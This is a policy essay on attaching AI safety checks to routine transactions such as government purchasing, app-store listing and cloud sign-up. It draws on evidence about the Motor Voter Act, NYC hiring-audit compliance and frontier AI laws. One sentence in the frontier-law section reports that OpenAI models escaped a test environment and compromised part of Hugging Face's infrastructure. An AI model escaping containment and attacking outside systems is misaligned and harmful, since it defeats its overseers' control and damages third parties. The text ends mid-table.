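# Attaching AI safety checks to routine transactions: lessons from Motor Voter for purchasing, app stores and cloud sign-up

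## What does it mean to attach a check to a routine transaction?

The US National Voter Registration Act of 1993, known as Motor Voter, placed voter registration in offices people were already visiting for other reasons. Under Section 5, an application for a driver's licence is also an application to register to vote, unless the applicant leaves the registration part unsigned. Offices that provide public assistance or serve people with disabilities must also give out registration forms and help people fill them in. Their staff may not lead anyone to believe that other services depend on registering (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Role in Voter Registration*, 2026).

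A legislature could attach other duties to other routine transactions. For example, it could require a safety check on deployed AI systems. A deployed system is an AI model together with the software, instructions and tools around it, in the form people use. The company behind such a system may sell to government agencies, submit an app to an app store, or open an account with a cloud company that rents out computing power and access to models. At any of these steps, someone could ask for a safety report or run a short test.

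A *host transaction* is a step that people already take for another reason, and the *host* is the office or company that runs it. The *attached duty* is whatever the law adds to that step. It can be an *offer*, which people may decline without loss, as when a driver ignores the voter registration form and still gets the licence. It can also be a *condition*, which people must meet before the host transaction goes through, such as the eye test at the same counter.

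### The four factors

An attached duty does its job only if the target passes through the host transaction, the host carries out the duty, the person or firm completes the step, and the result is right. Each factor counts only those who got through the one before, so the shares multiply:

**share of the target properly reached = coverage × offer rate × completion rate × accuracy**

- *Coverage* is the share of the target population that passes through the host transaction.
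- *Offer rate* is the share of host transactions in which the host carries out the attached duty.
- *Completion rate* is the share of people or firms offered the step who complete it.
- *Accuracy* is the share of completed steps whose result is correct.

In an invented example, a government wants a safety report on each of 1,000 deployed AI systems and tells cloud companies to ask for one at sign-up. The request can cover only the 600 systems that run on a cloud account. The cloud companies remember to ask in 80% of those cases, which leaves 480 systems. Firms file reports for 90% of these, or 432, and 70% of the reports describe the system correctly. Although each share is at least 60%, together they leave only about 30% of the systems (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7), or 302, with an accurate report. Getting every firm to file when asked would raise that total only to 336, while raising coverage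 from 60% to 90% would raise it to 454.

The formula treats all systems as equally important, so if the riskiest ones never open a cloud account, the 30% figure overstates what the scheme achieves. The factors also affect one another. A demanding check may push some firms towards a host that doesn't require one, and coverage then falls even though the completion rate at the first host stays high.

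### Binding the office or binding the firm

Motor Voter required the office to offer registration but left the citizen free to decline. A mandatory AI check would also bind the firm, which could not get a contract, listing or account without the report. This is the main difference between the two cases, and it affects every factor in the product. An eligible citizen who wants to vote has little reason to avoid the licence counter, but a firm that stands to lose a sale has reason to look for another host, argue that the rule doesn't cover its product, or write whatever report will get it through.

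Motor Voter is therefore most useful as evidence about the offer rate, meaning whether a busy office will reliably do an extra job for somebody else's benefit. It is much weaker evidence of how firms would behave if the check were a condition of the transaction. A government could stay closer to Motor Voter by offering the AI check, for example as a free test at cloud sign-up, but the firms with the worst systems would have the most reason to decline.

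### The chain from developer to user

It is also less obvious whom to ask. A voter registers for herself, whereas a deployed AI system usually has several organisations behind it. Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes:

1. A model developer trains a general-purpose language model and tests it before release.
2. A cloud host runs the model on its machines and rents out access.
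3. An app maker rents that access, writes the instructions that tell the model what a clinical note should contain, and connects it to patient records.
4. The hospital buys the product, chooses the settings and decides which wards get it.
5. Doctors use it, and patients live with the result.

Now suppose the assistant sometimes leaves a drug dose out of the note. The developer may have run hundreds of evaluations (tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) without testing for missing doses in this product. The cloud host knows who pays for the account. The app maker knows the instructions but may never see the corrected notes, and the hospital sees the corrections but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the software around it. If only one of them has a duty to check, it will lack some of the relevant information, and each can reasonably assume that another has done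 the checking.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe the same problem in the reporting of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States. Most reports reach the aviation regulator through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that had also come in from elsewhere. Wei and Heim conclude that AI incident reporting may likewise need several channels, each aimed at a different part of the supply chain. Their evidence concerns reports made after something has gone wrong. The difficulty is probably greater for a check made beforehand, because nobody can yet use an accident to work out where to look.

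### A duty without a host: New York City's hiring audits

New York City has tried a free-standing duty on the buyers in this chain. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. No step in the hiring process prompts employers to do this, and the city keeps no central register of audits.

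In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 students to act as job seekers and had them search the websites of 391 employers about four months after the law took effect. The students had up to 30 minutes per employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers with open jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could use the same software and have different legal duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. A missing report might mean that the employer has no such tool, that it has one and considers it out of scope, or that it is hiding a bad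 result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not how many should. The students also could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies, and the sample leaned towards employers that recruit Cornell graduates.

The results employers published looked suspiciously good. US discrimination law usually measures disparities by the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. A ratio below 0.8 invites scrutiny, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. In companion interviews, several auditors mentioned clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit.

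The problem persisted. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found only 44 public audit reports by early November 2024. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement ineffective. City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the auditors made test complaints about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. That department had received very few complaints, and Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, note that the law often relies on employers to identify themselves.

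Job boards could have been required to ask every employer posting a New York job either to upload its audit or to declare that it uses no covered tool. This would have supplied the missing denominator and given inspectors a declaration to check when an employer had no audit to upload. It would not have settled which employers were in scope or improved accuracy. Employers could still have read the definition narrowly, and many would have. In a follow-up survey by Wright and colleagues, 23 of the 26 employers that answered said the law did not apply to them.

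### Whom the AI safety laws bind

The best-known AI safety laws start with the developer, at the other end of the supply chain. California, New York and Illinois have adopted closely related statutes for "frontier" models, which they define by the amount of computation used in training. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) compares the three statutes and gives the corresponding European compute threshold.

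| Law | Whom it binds | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties above 10^25 operations; also makers and users of "high-risk" systems | Applies to general-purpose models; most high-risk duties have yet to start |

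The state laws require developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model and to notify the authorities of serious safety incidents. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework. In the hospital example, these duties apply only to the model developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that preceded the signed law, defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model or starts its training. An app maker that only writes instructions for a rented model does not meet that definition. The Illinois text deliberately omits such app makers because it concerns catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and leaves errors like a missing drug dose to other laws.

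For the firms they cover, these laws need a host less than New York City's did. As Crowell & Moring reported in July 2026, only a handful of models exceeded the 10^26 line, so a regulator could easily list their makers. Firms must still work out for themselves whether they qualify, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises, but a count of operations is harder to dispute than the weight a recruiter gives to a score. Large developers can also report incidents without a routine transaction to prompt them. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the events to the European Commission's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Doing without a host becomes harder as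 the number of covered models grows, and analysts cited by Crowell & Moring expect more than 200 models above the line by 2030.

The earlier Illinois text also contains a condition that is not attached to any routine transaction. From January 2027, it would bar the largest developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency. Developers would have to go to the agency just to file the statement, much as citizens once had to go to the election office just to register to vote.

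The case for attaching checks is therefore strongest in the middle and lower parts of the chain, where there are many firms and no regulator has a list of them. Lawmakers have been slow to consider the intermediaries there. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) noted that the EU's draft Act at the time treated websites that distribute models as neither developers nor users.

### When a third party makes a good enforcer

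Nobody appears to have published a comparison between AI checks and Motor Voter. Writers on AI policy more often reach for cars, aircraft, nuclear weapons or electricity, as Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action* remarks, and the nine industries that Wei and Heim studied run from dams to pharmaceuticals without touching voter registration. There is, however, an older legal literature on making one private party police another. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined liability for parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as an accountant who refuses to sign. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions for using it:

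1. The misconduct is serious, and workable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. The gatekeeper has too little private reason to prevent it already.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the burden on innocent third parties, which here would mean delay and paperwork for the many customers who were never going to cause harm.

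A licence office offering voter registration does not need to meet any of these conditions, because it is not preventing anything. They begin to matter once a transaction cannot go ahead unless the attached duty is met. For the cloud host in the hospital example, the third condition looks hardest to meet, because an app maker whose account application fails can try another cloud company or use its own machines to run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The fourth condition depends on how much a check that takes little effort can reveal.

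A checker's leverage also depends on who pays whom. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, contrasts hired auditors with large companies that regulators have told to police their business partners. The US Federal Trade Commission once ordered Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its privacy practices. The auditor's main sanction was refusing to sign, and Facebook could respond by hiring another auditor. A large company that is the client, or a partner the other side cannot do without, has more leverage because it can stop dealing with the other side. Van Loo stops short of endorsing this use of large companies, which he considers too new and too little studied, and he warns that a bad design would create unaccountable private power.

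On this reasoning, a government buyer is well placed to insist on an AI safety check because it is the one paying. An app store is also in a strong position where developers have no other good way to reach customers. A cloud company is in a weaker position because its income comes from the firms it would be checking. It is more like Facebook's auditor than like Facebook unless its competitors have to ask the same questions.

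## How did Motor Voter work, and how much did it change?

Motor Voter grew out of worry about low turnout. In 1988 just over half of voting-age Americans voted in the presidential election, the lowest share in 40 years, and many reformers blamed the effort of registering. During the 1970s Congress had considered registration by postcard and on election day, but neither became law. Michigan took a more modest step in 1975, when Richard Austin, who ran the state's elections as Secretary of State, introduced registration at driver's licence offices, mainly to reach young people and people who had recently moved.

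According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Voter Registration Act of 1993* (2013), President George H. W. Bush vetoed an earlier bill in 1992, President Clinton signed the Act in May 1993, and it took effect in most states on 1 January 1995. Supporters expected it to raise turnout at little cost. Opponents argued that longer voter rolls would not bring more people to the polls, and predicted fraud and expense.

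### At the licence counter

Section 5 of the Act turns a visit to the licence office into a registration in four steps:

1. A driver applies for a new licence or renews an old one. The voter registration form is part of the application, and the state may not make her repeat information that she has already given on the licence part.
2. She reads the conditions for voting, including citizenship, and signs under penalty of perjury that she meets them. If she does not sign, she has applied only for a licence.
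3. The licence office sends the completed registration part to election officials within 10 days. For forms it accepts in the last five days before registration closes, it has only five days, according to the statutory text in FindLaw's *52 U.S.C. § 20504*.
4. Election officials decide whether she is eligible and notify her of the result.

A driver who reports a new address for her licence also updates her address for voting, unless she says the change is not for voter registration. If a driver declines to register, the state must keep that confidential.

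The licence clerk therefore needs to know very little about election law. The office collects a signature and forwards the form to election officials, who judge eligibility. The state may ask only for the information those officials need to do that, prevent duplicate registrations and run the election.

Congress added two other routes because some citizens never apply for a licence. They can post a standard federal form, which every covered state must accept, or register at certain public offices, including those that handle public assistance. Supporters still expected most registrations to come through licence offices eventually. Herman, Hess and Groarke reported that just over 80% of adults had a driver's licence in *A Review of Academic Literature*, which the advocacy group Project Vote published in 2009.

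The Act gave the states no money for this. They could claim a reduced postal rate for registration mail, but the Postal Service said the lower rate came with a lower level of service. Twenty years after the Act passed, the Congressional Research Service reported that states still wanted federal funding.

Six states were exempt from Motor Voter. North Dakota has no voter registration, and Minnesota, Wisconsin, Wyoming, Idaho and New Hampshire let people register at the polling place on election day. Wyoming, Idaho and New Hampshire had adopted election-day registration only recently, which later gave researchers a useful comparison.

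### The first two years

The Federal Election Commission, which then reported to Congress on the Act, collected figures from 43 states and the District of Columbia. These jurisdictions handled 41.5 million registration applications or transactions in 1995 and 1996. *The Impact of the National Voter Registration Act of 1993*, the commission's report, breaks this total down by source.

| Source | Applications or transactions | Share |
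|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle offices | 13.7 million | 33.1% |
| Mail | 12.3 million | 29.7% |
| Public assistance offices | 2.6 million | 6.3% |
| Other offices chosen by the states | 1.7 million | 4.2% |
| Disability and armed forces offices | 0.3 million | 0.6% |
| All other sources | 10.8 million | 26.1% |

Many of these transactions did not add a voter. About a third were changes of name or address, and 5.2% were duplicates. Duplicates made up 6.5% of transactions at motor vehicle offices, and 14.6% at those in Michigan. The Commission classed the remaining 27.5 million transactions as new registrations, but that total is too high by more than a million because of Kansas alone. It includes 1.57 million new registrations from Kansas, which received only 377,000 applications and had 1.44 million registered voters.

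Some of the voter registration at motor vehicle offices would have happened without the Act. Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia told the Commission that they had run some form of motor voter programme before the Act. The Commission's figures for these places add up to about 7.5 million of the 13.7 million applications from motor vehicle offices. Some of the older programmes offered little more than a pile of forms, so the Act may have improved them.

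### Two registration rates for one year

The Commission's summary puts the 1996 national registration rate at 72.77% of the voting-age population, but the total in its state-by-state table is 76.25%. The lower figure counts 143.0 million "active" registrants, while the higher one also includes people the states had marked "inactive", for a total of 149.8 million. Postal records suggested that these people had moved, and they had neither answered a letter from election officials nor voted in the following federal election.

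The Act helped create this second group. It bars states from removing people from the rolls merely for not voting. If someone appears to have moved but does not confirm it, the state must wait to remove them until two federal general elections have passed without a reply or a vote.

For 1992 the table gives only one national registration rate, 70.60%, with no separate count of inactive names. Registration rose by 2.2 points using the active count for 1996 and by 5.7 points using the full count, but neither count is fully comparable with the 1992 rate. Old names can badly distort the rolls. In Alaska, the full count came to 110% of the adult population.

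In a Census Bureau survey, by contrast, only 66% of respondents said they were registered in 1996, the lowest figure for a presidential election since 1968. *Drivers Wanted* (Knack 1998) suggests that many people had forgotten signing a form at the licence office, which took only a few seconds. This is plausible but hard to check, and the official rolls contain too many outdated names to settle the question by themselves.

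The Commission reported that registration in the states covered by the Act had risen by 1.82 percentage points since 1992, or about 3.4 million people. That is roughly one additional registrant for every four applications at motor vehicle offices. The increase is not an estimate of the Act's effect, because registration would probably have changed anyway.

Without the Act, registration might well have fallen, so the Act may have prevented a decline as well as producing the recorded rise. National turnout dropped by more than five points between 1992 and 1996, and people who take little interest in an election have less reason to register for it. Yet registration rose in 1996, making it the first presidential election since 1972 in which registration rose while turnout declined. However, some states did not count inactive names separately, so slower deletion of old names there could look like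 growth in registration.

### Comparing states before the Act

Some states had adopted motor voter voluntarily, so researchers could estimate its effect before the federal law began. *Does Motor Voter Work?* (Knack, 1993) used registration and turnout figures for the nine national elections from 1976 to 1992. A revised version appeared in the *Journal of Politics* in 1995.

Knack's regression compared changes in turnout within the states that adopted motor voter with changes elsewhere at the same time. It did this by giving each state its own baseline and each election year its own national level. The state baselines were needed because Southern states had long had low turnout and hardly any of them had adopted motor voter. The national levels were needed because turnout was falling in much of the country for unrelated reasons. Knack also controlled for income, unemployment, other contests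 on the ballot and other registration rules.

The study separated "active" programmes from "passive" ones. In an active programme, a clerk or a question on the application asked every driver about registering, as the federal Act would later require. In a passive programme, the office at most left forms on a counter or handed them out on request. Passive programmes raised registration by an estimated 1.3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Active programmes had a much larger effect. The study's most useful result for anyone designing an attached duty is probably that making a form available did little unless the office also asked people about registering.

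Knack also measured how long each active programme had been running. With *D* as the number of consecutive national elections held under the programme, including the current one, the estimate was:

**effect on registration, in percentage points = 4.462 × D − 0.364 × D²**

The first term makes the effect grow with each election, and the second slows that growth. At the first election the formula gives 4.462 − 0.364, or about 4.1 points. At the fifth, eight years later, it gives 22.31 − 9.10, or about 13.2 points. Knack estimated turnout the same way.

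| National elections under the programme | Registration | Turnout, all elections | Turnout, presidential elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.1 points | +2.1 points | +1.3 points |
| 2 | +7.5 | +3.7 | +2.4 |
| 3 | +10.1 | +4.7 | +3.2 |
| 4 | +12.0 | +5.4 | +3.7 |
| 5 | +13.2 | +5.5 | +3.9 |

Knack describes the turnout effect as roughly half the registration effect, but it is closer to two-fifths by the fifth election and less than a third in presidential years. A simpler model, which recorded only whether a state had an active programme, gave a registration effect of 6.1 points because it averaged new programmes with mature ones.

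### Why the effect took years to appear

The delay came from the licence renewal cycle. Most states renewed licences every three to five years, and some less often, so a driver who had renewed just before the programme began might not return to the counter until several elections later.

By a rough calculation, licence renewals would have reached only about 37% of adults by the November 1996 election, even if every clerk had made the offer. The Act had been in force for 22 months at most. If renewals were spread evenly over a four-year cycle, about 46% of drivers would have renewed in that time, and about 80% of adults held licences. Counting first-time applicants and people changing address would raise the figure somewhat, while allowing for states that started late would lower it.

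In the four-factor formula, coverage depends on how often people return to the host as well as how many people use it. An AI check attached to opening a cloud account would miss every firm that already had an account, unless the duty also applied when the firm renewed a contract or changed its service.

### How far to trust the 13 points

The long-run estimates are based on few states. Only Michigan provides evidence on what happens after more than five elections, because it had the only active programme until shortly before the 1984 election. The formula predicts a decline beyond that point, but this may only reflect the shape of the curve Knack chose.

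The estimated effect on turnout was larger in midterm elections than in presidential ones, reaching 6.1 points by the fourth election. Knack had expected the reverse, because motor voter can affect turnout only by getting people registered, and registered people vote more often in presidential years. Knack did not explain the result, so the turnout figures deserve less confidence than the registration figures, even though outdated names on the rolls cannot inflate vote counts.

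Results from the states that chose motor voter may not apply to the states that the Act forced to adopt it. The states that chose it tended to have high participation already, which left fewer unregistered people to reach, so the Act might have had a larger effect in the remaining states. But states that choose a programme may also run it better than states forced to adopt it, and then the national effect would be smaller. Knack mentions both possibilities, and the data from before 1995 cannot show which matters more.

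Some people also had reasons not to register that a convenient form could not remove. Many courts drew jurors from voter registration lists, and Knack cites evidence that this discouraged people from registering. Forecasts of registration above 90% had assumed that nearly everyone would accept the offer to register.

### The disappointing election of 1996

Turnout fell in every state in 1996. By Knack's figures, national turnout dropped from 55.1% of the voting-age population to 49.0%, the lowest since 1924. The size of the fall varied from state to state, although the overall drop seemed to support the Act's opponents.

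Five states had made no important change to registration since 1992: Vermont, which had not yet implemented the Act; North Dakota; and three states where most or all voters could already register on election day. Turnout fell by an average of 9.6 points in these five states, compared with 6.1 points in the 34 states that had newly adopted effective motor voter programmes. Taken at face value, the difference suggests that the new programmes prevented a further fall of about 3.5 points in less than two years.

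However, the five comparison states were unusual. Their turnout had averaged 69.5% in 1992, against 55.7% in the new motor voter states, so they had further to fall. Knack compared these no-reform states with the 28 new motor voter states that had not challenged the Act in court. After he allowed for income, racial composition and other contests on the ballot, turnout still fell 3.2 points more in the no-reform states. Also allowing for each state's 1992 turnout cut this gap to 0.9 points, and it was no longer statistically significant. The 1996 election is therefore weak evidence that motor voter raised turnout, though it also came too early to be good evidence of failure.

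Election-day registration removes the separate registration step, so its effect on turnout should set a rough ceiling for reforms that only make that step easier. Knack (1998), in *Election-Day Registration*, estimated that it raised turnout in Idaho, New Hampshire and Wyoming by about six points in midterm elections and three in presidential ones. The ceiling is not exact, because parties encourage voting using lists that include people who register in advance but not those who register at the polls. Even so, the result makes very large effects from motor voter unlikely, and the presidential estimate is a little below the 3.9 points that Knack had earlier forecast for mature motor voter programmes.

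### Who registered, and did they vote?

In *Registering and Voting with Motor Voter*, Wolfinger and Hoffman (2001) studied people who used the new routes. Between January 1995 and the 1996 election, about 18.3 million people registered or updated their details at offices they were visiting on other business. Most of these were new registrations, although the Kansas error is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact proportion.

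Wolfinger and Hoffman used the Census Bureau's 1996 survey to compare people by where they had registered. People who registered at licence offices were better off than those who registered at public assistance offices, and registration at public assistance offices partly corrected the class bias of registration at licence offices. According to Herman and colleagues' summary of the results, 70% of the licence-office group voted in 1996, compared with 51% of the public assistance group. Wolfinger and Hoffman estimated that the licence-office group was 5 percentage points less likely to vote than people who had registered by older methods, and the public assistance group 10 points less likely.

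The Act's critics had feared lower turnout among motor voter registrants. In the District of Columbia's 1990 elections, only 30% of motor voter registrants voted, compared with nearly 60% of people who had registered in traditional ways. Lower turnout would be expected in both groups because 1990 was a midterm year. The 1996 percentages are also probably somewhat high because they rely on what people told interviewers. The Census Bureau found that 54.2% of adults reported voting that year, while official turnout was 49.8%.

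Some of these people would have registered by another route and voted anyway, so even an exact figure of 70% would not mean that the Act turned seven out of ten of them into voters. Someone who moves house, updates their address at the licence office and then votes appears in the statistics as a motor voter success, although they might otherwise have posted a form a month later. Wolfinger and Hoffman's figures describe the people who used the new routes. Estimating how many votes the Act added also requires a comparison such as Knack's, which has its own weaknesses.

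### Later estimates

Later studies agree more about registration than about turnout. According to Herman and colleagues, Martinez and Hill (1999) found no significant effect on state turnout in 1996. Compared with the states whose rules changed least, turnout was only about 0.3 percentage points higher in states that went from no programme to full compliance, and nearly two points lower in states that went from a weak programme to full compliance. Strengthening a weak programme seems unlikely to discourage voting, so the second result probably shows how much other differences between states can distort these comparisons.

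Brown and Wedeking (2006) studied a longer period, covering elections from 1980 to 2004. They found that the Act raised registration, most of all in states without an earlier motor voter programme, and made it more equal between social groups. They found little evidence that it raised overall turnout, because a smaller share of registered people voted. Hill (2003) likewise found that by 1998 the Act had reduced the registration advantage of older and better-educated people, but had a smaller effect on who voted.

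Part of the disagreement is unavoidable. Once nearly every state had similar rules, researchers lost the comparison group that had made Knack's first study possible. Most published studies also stopped at 1996, before the first full cycle of renewals had ended. As Herman and colleagues complain, researchers usually recorded a state as complying without measuring how well its offices carried out the law. If clerks in a "complying" state often failed to offer registration, a study would underestimate the effect of offering it.

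The evidence that Motor Voter raised registration is therefore fairly strong, although the 13-point figure is a forecast from a few early adopters. Estimates of the effect on turnout in serious studies range from almost nothing to a gain of several points. A smaller effect on turnout makes sense, because the reform made registering easier but gave nobody a new reason to vote. Attaching safety reports to AI transactions would leave a similar gap between the number of reports filed and the number of products made safer.

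### The licence office in 2024

The Congressional Research Service found that the national registration rate rose by more than seven percentage points between 1992 and 2012. Election law also changed in other ways during that period, notably through the Help America Vote Act of 2002, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to Motor Voter.

The licence office is still one of the main places where Americans register to vote. The federal Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* counts 103.5 million registration transactions between the registration deadlines for the 2022 and 2024 general elections. Motor vehicle departments supplied 32.2% of them, almost the same share as in 1995–96. Another 26.4% came from automatic registration, which registers eligible people unless they opt out. Online registration supplied 14.4%, while mail, email and fax together had fallen to 8.5%.

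These shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some jurisdictions did not report every category. They also count transactions of all kinds, so the 32.2% is not the share of the country's 211 million active registrations that licence offices created, nor does it measure how many people would otherwise have stayed off the rolls.

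## Why did some offices not offer registration?

Many offices in complying states were not offering registration, though studies of Motor Voter's effect on turnout usually assumed they were. Public assistance and disability offices, whose duties come from Section 7 of the Act, had the worst record.

Congress wrote Section 7 because offering registration only at licence offices would mostly have helped drivers, who already had higher registration rates. When someone applies for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or another covered benefit, the office must ask whether she wants to register to vote. It must ask again when she renews her claim or changes her address. Staff must record her answer, give her as much help with the voter form as they would with the agency's own forms, and send the completed form to election officials.

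Section 5 makes the voter form part of the driver's licence application, so a clerk who hands over a lawful application has already offered registration. Section 7 lets public assistance agencies use a separate form. Staff then have to keep that form in stock, remember to hand it over and send it to election officials they otherwise never deal with. Clients have to write out their names and addresses again after a long application about their income and household. *Using Medicaid Automatic Voter Registration to Address Persistent Voter Registration Problems* (Hess, 2023) traces the difference between the two sections to compromises in Congress. Many agencies came to give the form only to clients who asked for one, which is illegal, and investigators found many offices with no forms at all.

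Caseworkers had other priorities, and the officials who were supposed to supervise them had little power. Hess, Hanmer and Nickerson explain in *Encouraging Local Compliance with Federal Civil Rights Laws* that county offices usually handle registration under a state social services department. The state's chief election official has to coordinate it but doesn't control the offices' budgets or appointments. That official can complain to the governor or the US Justice Department, but doing so risks a quarrel with another agency, and for years the Justice Department rarely acted on complaints.

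### Two explanations for the fall in applications

Voter registration applications at public assistance offices peaked in the Act's first two years, even though some states were still resisting the law. By 2005–06 they had fallen by 79%, according to Project Vote's *Registering Low-Income Voters through Public Assistance Agencies in Missouri*. The national totals below come from *Increasing Compliance with Section 7 of the National Voter Registration Act*, which the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights published in 2016.

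| Two-year period | Applications from public assistance offices |
|---|---|
| 1995–96 | 2.60 million |
| 1997–98 | 1.55 million |
| 1999–2000 | 1.31 million |
| 2001–02 | 1.00 million |
| 2003–04 | 1.05 million |
| 2005–06 | 0.53 million |
| 2007–08 | 0.96 million |
| 2009–10 | 1.14 million |
| 2011–12 | 1.80 million |
| 2013–14 | 1.61 million |

Voting rights groups blamed neglect. *Ten Years Later, A Promise Unfulfilled* (Kavanagh, Mayo and colleagues, 2005) reported on visits to welfare offices for Project Vote, the think tank Demos and the community organising group ACORN. Some offices did not offer registration. Others left out clients who applied by post or phone, and some regional directors did not know they had to offer registration. Between 1995–96 and 2003–04, registration applications from public assistance offices fell by 60% while those from all other sources rose by 22%, so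 Americans in general had not lost interest in registering.

Muhlhausen and Tyrrell (2008) gave a different explanation in *Welfare Reform a Factor in Lower Voter Registration at Public Assistance Offices*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Caseloads fell substantially after Congress replaced the main cash welfare programme in 1996, so offices had fewer people to ask. They compared 45 states and the District of Columbia from 1995 to 2006, giving each state its own baseline, as Knack did, and controlling for factors including unemployment, income and the election calendar. A 1% fall in the cash welfare caseload was associated with a fall of about 0.49% in registrations at public assistance offices.

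That estimate is too small to explain the whole 79% decline. At 0.49% for every 1%, even the disappearance of the entire cash welfare caseload would give a fall of only about half. The caseload effect was also no longer statistically significant when Muhlhausen and Tyrrell used all the years and gave each two-year period its own national level. It became significant again when they left out 1995–96, which they consider abnormal because opponents of welfare reform probably urged claimants to register then. They offer no direct evidence of this, but they are right that the starting point matters. By the totals in the table, about half of the ten-year fall came between the first two periods. Kavanagh and colleagues, who corrected arithmetic errors in the federal reports, put the 1997–98 total at only 1.30 million, which would raise that share to 63%.

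Cash welfare was also only one of the covered benefits. The number of households on food stamps fell by 27% between 1995–96 and 2001–02, while applications to register to vote fell by 62%. By 2006 several hundred thousand more adult citizens were on food stamps than a decade earlier, yet applications were at their lowest.

A third possibility is that the offices ran out of unregistered clients. Jason Torchinsky, a lawyer who testified to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, argued that mostly the same people claim benefits every year, so new registrations would inevitably decline. Lisa Danetz of Demos replied that food stamps and Medicaid reach a much broader group than cash welfare. People on low incomes also move often, and a move usually means new voter paperwork. According to Hess, 34% of low-income citizens had lived at their address for less than three years, compared with 20% of wealthier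 citizens.

### What happened after the lawsuits

A court order could have done little to reverse the decline if smaller caseloads or a shortage of unregistered clients had caused most of it. The best-documented test is Missouri, where public assistance offices took 143,135 registration applications in 1995–96 but only 15,568 in 2005–06, or fewer than 8,000 a year. In 2007 Project Vote and ACORN asked for a voter registration form at 11 offices of the state's Department of Social Services, and none could produce one. Of the 53 people they surveyed who had met a caseworker there, only four recalled being offered registration.

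ACORN and Dionne O'Neal, a benefits claimant, sued the department in April 2008. In emails that reached the court, staff acknowledged that half the counties in a 21-county survey did not routinely provide voter registration forms. Two employees had discussed completed applications that had been piling up for more than a year, through several elections. In July 2008 a federal judge ordered the department to comply immediately. Each office had to name a responsible person within 15 days and keep records that the court could verify.

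The offices took 8,083 applications in the second half of August, more than in an average year before the order. By the end of November 2009 they had taken 180,403, according to Project Vote.

The longer-run total is less certain. Common Dreams' *New Jersey Failing to Offer Voter Registration to Low-Income Residents* (2013), a press release from voting rights groups, puts it at more than 500,000 in the four years after the court action. Hess, using figures that states report to the federal government, gives about 220,000. The higher total fits the monthly counts better, since offices were taking about 11,000 applications a month in 2009, or 528,000 over four years at that rate. If Hess's figure is right, applications fell sharply soon afterwards. If not, the federal data missed many of them. Even on the lower figure, the yearly rate rose about sevenfold.

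Ohio settled a similar case in 2009. According to the press release, applications rose from 25,000 a year to more than 200,000. Hess gives a smaller increase, from nearly 40,000 in the two years ending in 2004 to an average of more than 250,000 every two years after the settlement, or roughly from 20,000 to 125,000 a year.

Such a jump within weeks could not have come from the recession, which was bringing more people to benefit offices, or from the presidential election four months after Missouri's order. Missouri's counts also stayed between about 9,000 and 12,000 a month throughout 2009, when there was no federal general election, so the offices had not run out of people who wanted to register.

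Hess also found that applications fell sharply after compliance agreements expired. These agreements typically last two to four years. The finding covers the 22 states that had one at some point between 2002 and 2020, and it held even after Hess allowed for the size of the benefit programmes.

Neglect explains most of the failure to offer registration in the states that faced lawsuits. Advocates picked those states for their poor records, so neglect may explain less elsewhere. Smaller welfare caseloads probably account for part of the early national decline.

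### Could a reminder do the same job?

Lawsuits are slow and expensive, so Hess and colleagues tested gentler methods with officials in two large states before the 2010 midterm elections. In the first state, benefit office staff had to take a 14-minute online course on their voter registration duties that ended with a short quiz. The researchers randomly assigned 120 local jurisdictions to receive the course announcement in August or November. They compared the applications each group submitted in September and October, when only the August group had received the announcement.

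In the second state, they randomly divided 93 counties into three groups. One group received an email reminding managers of the law. Another received the same email plus the county's number of applications over the previous three months and encouragement to beat it. The third group received nothing.

| Prompt | Average without it | Average with it | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
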